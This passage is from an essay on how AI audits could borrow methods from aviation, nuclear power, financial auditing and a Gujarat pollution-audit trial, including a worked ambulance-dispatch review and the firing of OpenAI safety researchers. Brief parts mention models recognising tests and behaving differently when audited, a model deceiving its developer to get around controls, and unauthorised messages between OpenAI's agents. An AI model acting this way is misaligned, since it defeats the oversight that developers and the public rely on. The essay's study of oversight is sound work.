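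Even a well-timed audit is useless if its findings stay with the team that made them, as happened with the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw about six weeks before the attack.

### Schedules and testing times in practice

Laws mostly require audits and reviews at fixed intervals. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to reassess their own frameworks at least every 12 months. Developers carry out the Californian and European reviews themselves, without an outside auditor. None of these intervals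 appears to be based on an estimate of how fast a failure would develop.

Tests before release are tied to a change, which suits sudden faults, but outside testers often get little time.

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
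| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. It leaves out the many tests whose length nobody disclosed, so the figures may not be typical. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations, but none of the five tests in the table lasted that long. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

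A short test is less likely to find an existing fault, and it can't show directly how a system will change over a year of use. Aircraft manufacturers address the second problem by wearing out a whole airframe on the ground, and after the Aloha accident the NTSB recommended testing each type to at least twice its expected service life. AI testers can do something similar for failures that build up inside the system, for example by simulating a thousand-message conversation or a hundred rounds of summarising in an afternoon. They would find it much harder to speed up the months in which human reviewers learn to trust an assistant.

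### When nobody knows the window

Setting an interval for AI audits is difficult mainly because nobody knows the detection window for most failures. Engineers can measure crack growth in a laboratory and check the result against thousands of similar aircraft, but nobody has comparable data on how fast an AI system's safeguards weaken or its users become careless. The estimates above for the Hugging Face attack and the Claude bug each come from a single case and were made too late to help.

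Engineers who don't know the right interval sometimes start with a short one and lengthen it as inspections keep finding no problems, a process called age exploration. Efficient Plant's *Selecting Accurate PM Task Frequencies* describes how United Airlines used it over four years to extend the overhaul interval of a hydraulic pump from about 6,000 hours to 14,000. AI companies could try this with the parts of their organisation that change slowly. It would work badly for models, because a developer would probably replace a model long before finding the right interval. It is also dangerous when inspections can't detect some kinds of failure, because each clean result lengthens the interval without showing that the system is sound.

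If analysts can't establish a reliable minimum for the window, NAVAIR's manual tells them to look for an earlier warning sign and, if that fails, to stop relying on inspection for that fault. They might instead replace the part at a fixed age, whatever its condition. Similarly, the benefits office could move reviewers to other work after a few months, without waiting for evidence that they have stopped reading. The retailer could cap daily refunds to limit the loss from a fault that goes unnoticed until the next audit.

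## What does a questioning attitude change in a review?

Reviewers sometimes see a sign of trouble and explain it away. OpenAI released GPT-4o even though its testers felt that the model was slightly off. The nuclear industry calls the opposite habit, challenging assumptions and odd signs, a questioning attitude. Financial auditors have a similar duty, called professional scepticism.

### Definitions in nuclear power and accounting

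The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists a questioning attitude among nine traits of a good safety culture. It describes the trait as avoiding complacency and continually challenging existing conditions and activities to find discrepancies that could lead to mistakes. *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), from the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), adds challenging assumptions and anomalies, stopping work when conditions are uncertain, and planning for mistakes even while expecting success.

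The NRC's *Questioning Attitude*, a leaflet from 2014, describes how staff with this attitude work. They investigate an abnormal reading before they blame the instrument, and they challenge a surprising test result instead of rationalising it. In the leaflet's fictional example, a hospital has just upgraded the software of a radiotherapy machine. An error message stops a medical physicist from transferring a patient's treatment plan. He treats the message as an obstacle rather than a warning, and after several attempts he types the plan in by hand. The software then changes one of the settings without his noticing. Nobody does the independent check that the hospital's procedure requires, and the radiation hits the wrong tissue.

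ISA 200, the basic international standard for financial audits, defines professional scepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. GAO's *Professional Judgment*, guidance for auditors of US government bodies, uses almost the same words. According to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025), auditors must plan and perform their work recognising that the accounts may be materially wrong.

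The IAASB recently strengthened its standard on fraud, and the new version, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. According to an IAASB (2025) fact sheet, auditors must stay alert for fraud risks they had not identified earlier, and must design tests that favour neither confirming nor contradicting what managers tell them. The revision also adds a "stand-back" requirement, under which auditors must reconsider their evidence as a whole.

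Financial auditors need scepticism mainly because managers supply most of the evidence and may want to deceive them. In nuclear plants, a questioning attitude mainly guards against staff growing too familiar with a plant that has always worked. A reviewer of an AI system probably needs to guard against both deception and their own familiarity with the system.

### How Challenger's O-ring damage became normal

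On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, with the second as a backup.

The designers expected gas never to damage the rings that sealed the shuttle's boosters. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring by about a twentieth of an inch. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated, and the flights continued. When erosion reappeared in early 1984, they calculated the maximum depth it could reach. Tests showed that a ring would still seal with damage slightly deeper than that, so they accepted erosion within the calculated limit.

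After a cold launch in January 1985, engineers found that gas had blown past a primary O-ring. That April, gas burned through a primary O-ring and began to erode its backup. NASA imposed a formal launch constraint in response, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People notice a departure from what they expected, analyse it, accept it, and then use it as the standard for judging the next one. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's rules. Each acceptance had a supporting analysis and a signature. The energy supplier's 12-week average has the same weakness, because past departures become part of the standard for judging new ones.

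On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had in effect been asked to prove the launch was unsafe. INPO instead requires people to show that an action is safe before they proceed.

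The engineers' case looked weak because the discussion focused on flights with damaged rings. Some of that damage occurred in warm weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the flights without damage. Of 21 launches at 61°F or above, only four had shown signs of O-ring damage, while every colder launch had.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use the loss of Challenger in *Unsafe at any AUC* to argue that such disasters are usually foreseeable. People in various teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but the organisation did not put their knowledge together. OpenAI similarly did not put together the warning signs that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

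### Five acts for one review

The NRC says it did not develop its traits for use in inspections. An inspector can check whether and when a reviewer took certain steps, but can't see the reviewer's attitude.

Suppose an ambulance service has an AI system that listens to emergency calls, writes a summary for the call handler and suggests how urgently to send help. The system has worked in the south of the region for a year, and the service wants to extend it to the north. The developer says the system is safe because it agreed with doctors on the priority of 98% of recorded test calls. The service hires an outside reviewer.

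**Writing down detection assumptions.** The service assumes that ambulance crews will report any patient who turns out to be much sicker than the system suggested. The reviewer writes this assumption down and decides to reject it if crews reported fewer than 80% of the low-priority patients who ended up in intensive care. She then asks for the hospital's existing records, which list 50 such patients. The crews reported only 19 of them, so the service can no longer count on crews to catch the system's mistakes.

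**Recording doubts against the safety argument.** Engineers call a reason why a safety argument might be wrong a defeater. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds, and the reviewer can think of one of each:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the conclusion is false. The system once gave a low priority to a caller who was having a stroke.
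- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The doctors may have seen the system's suggestion before they chose a priority.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the conclusion. All the test calls came from the south, while many callers in the north live on remote farms with poor phone signal.

Each defeater, or doubt about the argument, stays open until somebody answers it with evidence. Confidence in the argument should grow as people eliminate its defeaters, but the list of defeaters will not include doubts that nobody thought of.

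**Varying the procedure.** ISA 240 has long required financial auditors to make part of their work unpredictable, for instance by visiting without notice or testing accounts they would normally skip. The reviewer examines weekday calls, as the service expects. She also picks a night shift at random and arrives that evening to watch it, because even honest staff tend to do their best work when they know which day will be reviewed.

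A questioning attitude can let one person's unease delay a release. For example, a call handler with twenty years' experience tells the reviewer that the AI's call summaries make callers "sound too calm". He can't say what is wrong, and all the test scores are good. The service has agreed beforehand that one experienced person's unease can delay the release for three days, and that a manager who wants to go ahead sooner must give a signed, written reason. Two colleagues use the time to compare 200 recordings with their summaries and find that the summaries leave out gasps and long pauses.

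**Following an odd sign to its cause.** The developer tested 5,000 calls, but the scores cover only 4,988. The developer guesses that the other 12 files were corrupted. The reviewer plays them and hears the caller stop speaking in every one. The system cuts out silence before it transcribes a call, which also explains the calm summaries. In these 12 calls it cut so much that no usable transcript remained, and the scoring program skipped them. Counting them as errors lowers the score only from 98.0% to 97.8%, but some of these callers may have been unconscious.

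The reviewer in this story was lucky, since two of her leads had the same cause. In a real review, many odd signs will turn out to be trivial. All five acts can also decay into paperwork. Kroll and colleagues warn about safety activities that people perform for their own sake, without asking whether they reduce any risk. Another auditor can look for signs of this in the files:

| Act | Sign that it has become a formality |
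|---|---|
| Writing down detection assumptions | The refuting result has a later date than the data |
| Recording defeaters | Someone closed most of them just before the release, without new evidence |
| Varying the procedure | The "random" choices keep falling on the same sites and shifts |
| Letting unease hold a release | Managers override every hold, or nobody has ever asked for one |
| Following odd signs | Explanations contain "probably" and no test of the explanation |

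### Experiments on scepticism and imagined failure

The experimental evidence comes mostly from financial auditing. Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, studied 96 auditors at a large Dutch firm, from seniors to partners. They compared a measure of neutrality, in which the auditor neither believes nor disbelieves managers, with a measure of presumptive doubt, in which the auditor assumes some dishonesty until the evidence suggests otherwise. Presumptive doubt was the better predictor of sceptical judgements on an invented case, especially when the client's controls were weak. The study compared auditors who already differed in character, so it doesn't show whether training would make less sceptical auditors more sceptical, and more sceptical judgements aren't necessarily more accurate.

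Scepticism can also harm an auditor's career. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked supervisors to rate an auditor who had followed up a suspicious inconsistency, which took extra time. The auditor's behaviour was always the same, but some supervisors learned that it had uncovered a misstatement and others that it had not. The second group gave lower ratings. *A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* (2019), by Brazel and other colleagues, reports the same effect.

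Rating reviewers by whether their suspicions prove correct works badly when failures are rare. If only one suspicion in twenty leads to a real fault, a reviewer who follows up all twenty may get nineteen poor ratings and one good one, and will soon learn to stop. A company could avoid this by rating reviewers on whether a suspicion was reasonable and how well they pursued it, preferably before anyone knows the result.

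Another technique is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed and write down why. Advocates often cite *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. Placing the event in the past or the future made little difference in itself. The study did not measure whether the reasons were correct, so it does not support the advocates' frequent claim that a premortem makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes.

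Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They had 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons. This is useful if people are usually overconfident, but not if the plan is good. A better test for AI would be to give two groups of reviewers the same systems with planted faults, have only one group do a premortem, and count the faults each group finds.

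### Hindsight and false alarms

Sceptics can point out that people usually diagnose normalised deviance after a disaster. Engineers also accept many anomalies that never hurt anyone, but few people write about those. If Challenger had landed safely, the same decisions might have passed for sound engineering. It is easy to call people complacent when the damage is already known.

This objection is partly right, and it is a good reason to judge reviewers by what they wrote at the time. But the pattern can be visible in advance. A reviewer can search the files for limits that somebody relaxed soon after the system exceeded them, and ask what evidence supported each new limit, other than that nothing terrible had happened yet. Sometimes there is good evidence that the original limit was too strict. Thiokol's tests were reasonable evidence about the depth of erosion, but they gave little reassurance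 about a ring stiffened by cold.

False alarms are a more practical problem. Suppose the ambulance service updates its system 50 times a year, and two of the updates contain a serious fault. If experienced staff feel uneasy about one of the faulty updates and six of the sound ones, the three-day rule causes seven holds, or 21 days of delay, to catch one fault. That delay seems acceptable for a system that sorts emergency calls, though perhaps not for one that recommends films. If staff objected to half of the sound updates, the delay would grow to 75 days and the holds would still catch only one fault. Managers would soon start overriding every hold.

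The acts also differ in how much they disrupt work. Writing down an assumption takes a few minutes and delays nobody. Only the power to hold a release is disruptive, so the service should limit how long a hold can last and say what will happen during it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is similar. INPO likewise wants organisations to respond to problems in proportion to their significance, while keeping a low threshold for reporting them.

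### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the ambulance review, the call handler was willing to tell an outsider about a vague worry. INPO expects nuclear staff to speak candidly with auditors and regulators, and plants to have a confidential way to raise concerns without going through line managers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, which led to a public dispute over whether its staff could safely be that candid.

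Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes how OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety arguments. While looking for the source of a leak about the design of OpenAI's models, the company's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

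OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It said in an NPR report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denies firing anyone for raising concerns, and a research leader told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had made after their dismissal. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct without disclosing specifics.

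Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they acted within the norms of the time and that the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

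Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

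The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. An auditor could check for this effect by comparing the number of concerns staff raise with the number of problems found in other ways. If concerns fall while problems don't, fear is a likely explanation.

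Candour also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. If this is accurate, the employees had questioned the detection assumption before the attack and raised it with people who could act on it.

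Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, so employees need to know what they may tell an outsider. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set this out clearly. Anthropic has partly done this in its agreement with METR. Its employees should share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as model architecture, which it considers especially likely to leak. An auditor can test a rule like this by asking a few employees, in confidence, what they think they may say.

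## Do audit methods from other sectors work for AI?

Professional scepticism comes from accounting, and damage tolerance from aviation. Both sectors have audited for decades, but that doesn't prove their methods are effective, and methods that work on aircraft may not work on AI systems.

### A trial among polluting factories

Some of the best evidence that audits can reduce harm comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential for pollution had to send the regulator a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 of these factories for two years. They picked about half at random for a reform with four parts:

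1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The researchers also sent engineers to factories under the old system to check how accurate the ordinary audits were. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an invented number would attract little attention. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile factory would have cost roughly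 40,000.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory complied. The reform cut that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest improved most. They had reason to take an honest audit seriously, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten in the year before the trial.

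Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Most of the factories made textiles, and all were in one state. The auditors measured pollutants already on a list. The trial is strong evidence that better incentives make auditors report known failures honestly, but it doesn't show whether they would find a failure that nobody had listed.

### How people discover fraud

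Fraud is a harder test for auditors because the culprits hide it. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and internal audits uncovered 15%. External audits uncovered only about 2%, although 83% of the victims had their accounts audited externally. The typical fraud lasted 12 months, long enough for an annual audit to take place.

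External audits may still be useful despite these figures. External auditors look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, and half of the frauds cost $104,000 or less. The frauds that external auditors found typically cost more than twice as much as those uncovered by tips. The figures also leave out undetected frauds and any that people decided not to attempt because they expected an audit.

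Organisations that used surprise audits found fraud after 8 months, compared with 16 months for those that didn't, and lost half as much. Surprise probably helps, but organisations that pay for such audits may also have better controls in general.

Just over half of the tips came from employees and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. AI companies can learn of failures in the same way, as Anthropic did when users complained about Claude. It is less clear how to get more tips. ACFE's figures give little support to its claim that fraud training makes employees more than twice as likely to give a useful tip. The claim is based on the finding that 71% of the employees who gave one had been trained, but 67% of the organisations offered training, so the figure is close to what one would expect if training made no difference.

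### Audits of the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of accounting firms that audit public companies. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures for the six largest firms.

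| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Across all the firms inspected, inspectors faulted 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The rate was higher for audits of brokerages, at 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

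The PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted only one restatement of accounts tied to the 312 audits inspected at these six firms in 2025.

The sharp improvement at the Big Four is in doubt. EY credits its own results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8%. It suggests, speculatively by its own account, that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

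A regulator's standards can drift, as a language-model judge's can, and re-scoring old cases could help detect the drift in both. The PCAOB could mix a few audits from 2023 into its inspectors' work, without telling them the original results, and see whether they still find as many faults. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would need a check like this on its own standards.

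### Five conditions that help inspectors

Aircraft are easier to inspect than AI systems for at least five reasons.

| Condition | Aircraft | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know how the thing decays | They can calculate how fast most cracks grow | They know some of the mechanisms but hardly any of the speeds |
| Many similar units exist, and owners pool their failure records | Thousands of similar aircraft, with shared records | Many copies of a few models, with little sharing |
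| The thing doesn't respond to inspection | A crack can't hide | Models can recognise tests, and staff can prepare for a visit |
| Inspectors have a legal right of entry | Regulators can inspect an airline and ground its aircraft | Outside auditors mostly depend on the company's consent |
| Change is slow compared with inspection | Cracks usually take years to become dangerous | Developers release major models every few months and can make smaller updates at any time |

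AI fails each condition at least in part, but some methods don't depend on the condition that fails.

### When nobody can predict the decay

AI systems usually deteriorate because the model becomes less suited to the conditions it is used in, or because the people who check its work become less attentive, not because the stored model wears out as metal does. Nobody can yet calculate how fast this deterioration happens.

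Damage tolerance therefore only partly carries over to AI. Comparing results with a fixed baseline still works, because auditors only need to measure the same thing repeatedly. Limits on the damage a fault can do, such as the retailer's cap on daily refunds, also still work.

AI is easier to audit than an aircraft in one respect. A developer can keep an exact copy of an old model and run it beside the new one, whereas an airline can't restore a fuselage to its condition of ten years ago. Comparing models this way doesn't show how people have changed, such as the reviewers in a benefits office, because the office can't keep a copy of them as they were in their first month.

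### When few organisations share their records

When an airline finds a crack in one aircraft, other owners of that type can check theirs. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, so a fault found at one customer probably exists at others that use the model in the same way. But a thousand copies of one model all share the same weaknesses, so they provide much less independent evidence than a thousand aircraft with different histories. Records about a model also become somewhat less useful when the developer replaces it.

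Records of how well people check AI output should stay useful for longer than records about a particular model. If fifty benefits offices used AI assistants, they could pool figures on how many planted errors their reviewers caught after one month, six months and a year. These figures would give other offices a first estimate of how fast reviewers' attention fades, and would probably still be relevant after a change of model. A single office could learn this only after its own reviewers' attention had faded.

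### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century, partly because of a crash that such a report might have prevented.

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

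The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This method suits unanticipated failures because people can report problems that nobody listed in advance. But the number of reports doesn't measure safety, because a rise may mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them.

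The unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents in May 2026 were a near miss. A shared reporting system might have alerted both the staff who handled the July outage and other developers.

AI has several partial substitutes. The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in 2020, accepts reports of events that nearly caused harm, but it relies heavily on news reports, which seldom cover near misses. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. Some developers also publish accounts of their own failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the cases described earlier, though usually after users or victims have noticed the problem.

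Incident-reporting laws cover few near misses. California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most categories of incident require actual harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which it defines as those that have already caused harm or breached fundamental rights.

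Kroll and colleagues want organisations to examine themselves critically after near misses as well as after safety violations. This is easier if staff can report an event without first proving that it mattered. The benefits office could start right away with a shared form where reviewers note any wrong refusal they nearly approved, and a promise that managers won't use the form to rate them.

### When the system reacts to the auditor

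Unlike a crack in an aircraft, a factory's emissions can be reduced just for an inspection. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its filters for the day. AI auditors may face the same problem, since both the company and the model could behave differently during an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, such as training a model on the test questions.

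Methods from finance and pollution control should work better for AI than those from aircraft maintenance, because they are designed for cases where someone may resist the audit or prepare for it. Auditors can arrive unannounced, have a second team repeat some of the tests, and compare test results with records of ordinary use. A model may still recognise a test, but each of these methods makes it harder for good behaviour during the audit to hide bad behaviour afterwards.

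AI also makes it easier to check the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Polluting a river for such a test would do harm, but a regulator could include a model with a planted fault among the real ones. AuditBench tested its AI agents this way. An auditor who reported nothing wrong with that model would have missed the fault or concealed it. The regulator would learn less about unanticipated failures, because someone has to think of a fault before planting it.

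### When auditors have no right to enter

AI auditors are in a weaker position than auditors in some other sectors. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a factory that failed to submit an audit. In the US, the audit regulator, the PCAOB, must by law inspect audit firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year. Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers usually grant access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but only in particular circumstances and not as part of routine inspections.

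Outsiders without a right of entry can still test the public product, and customers can study their own records, as Michigan Medicine did with Epic's sepsis model. Neither method works for a model that the developer uses only internally.

A buyer can also create a right of entry by contract. The benefits office could refuse to buy an assistant unless its supplier agreed to admit auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include auditing requirements when they buy AI, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. They also want such contracts to require leading AI companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The insurer would then have a financial reason to ask for an audit.

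Other parts of the Gujarat reform would be harder to copy. Forty-two audit firms worked on the factories in the first year, and any of them could take the same readings. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and few organisations can assess them in depth. Apollo and Goodfire do different work, so choosing between them at random would make little sense. A central fund seems more practical. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

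### When the system changes faster than the audits

Annual audits still suit governance, which changes slowly. For the model itself, Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever possible. A company could then rerun earlier tests on each new update, which takes far less time than inspecting a rebuilt aircraft.

Automation works best for failures that auditors already know how to test for. People still need time to investigate anything odd, however often the developer releases models, and more frequent superficial audits can't replace that investigation. If a company updates its model every week and a proper investigation takes a month, the auditors will often finish auditing a version that nobody uses any more. The company could slow its updates or keep a riskier feature switched off until the auditors catch up.

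### What to borrow, and from whom

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to quickly adopt the best practices of older industries. They argue that this is possible despite concerns about AI companies' secrets, because other companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms.

Safety engineers make a different case for borrowing methods from other sectors. Kroll and colleagues argue that traditional concepts of safety still apply to AI. They want the field to adopt systems safety, the approach behind STPA, which looks for danger in how people, organisations and technology interact. But they are sceptical of much current AI auditing, and count audits that focus on the model among the "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" that people perform without considering how they lead to safer outcomes.

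They worry that such methods give false assurance. One of their examples is software that decided which American patients should receive extra care, using the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. The software underestimated Black patients' needs because less money goes to their care than to that of other patients with the same conditions. The developers had been concerned about bias, but their choice of measure hid it. The software might well have passed an audit of how accurately it predicted costs.

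Evidence from one setting can also mislead people in another. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. According to Kroll and colleagues, the version in the 737 MAX differed in key ways that nobody told the pilots about. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it relied on an audit of a chatbot to show that an agent built on the same model was safe.

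Known flaws in auditing have also persisted in older sectors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, despite repeated calls for one. When the US Congress overhauled financial auditing in 2002, it did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea. If AI companies copy financial auditing as it stands, they will also copy the conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat, where firms chose and paid their own auditors.

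Supporters of audits can fairly argue that failures under an audit regime don't show that people would be better off without one. Most of the evidence about older sectors comes from studies of failures, and few people document the crashes that inspections prevented.

### Facts and purposes

Brundage and colleagues agree with critics that audits should look beyond the model, and they warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Their main factual disagreement is whether auditors can avoid this. Brundage and colleagues think that high standards, deep access and independent auditors would prevent it, while critics expect commercial pressure to turn even a well-designed audit into a formality. The Gujarat trial supports both views. Most of the false reports disappeared once the incentives changed, but the old system already had rules against false reporting and, on paper, severe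 penalties.

They also differ over what an audit is for. Brundage and colleagues want to give users, investors and insurers justified confidence, so that people can adopt AI widely. Kroll and colleagues think that an organisation can reduce risk but never finish making a system safe, and they judge any safety activity by whether it reduces risk. Suppose the benefits office passes an accurate audit, and its managers are so reassured that they stop checking on the reviewers. The audit gave them confidence that was justified at the time, but it also made the office less safe.

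More evidence could show whether audits reduce harm, though it can't settle what an audit should be for. There are too few frontier developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat, but many more organisations use AI. A government could randomly choose half of 200 benefits offices and have auditors examine the AI assistant and the people who review its drafts. A year later, researchers could send the same set of drafts with known errors through all 200 offices and count how many wrong decisions each group approved.
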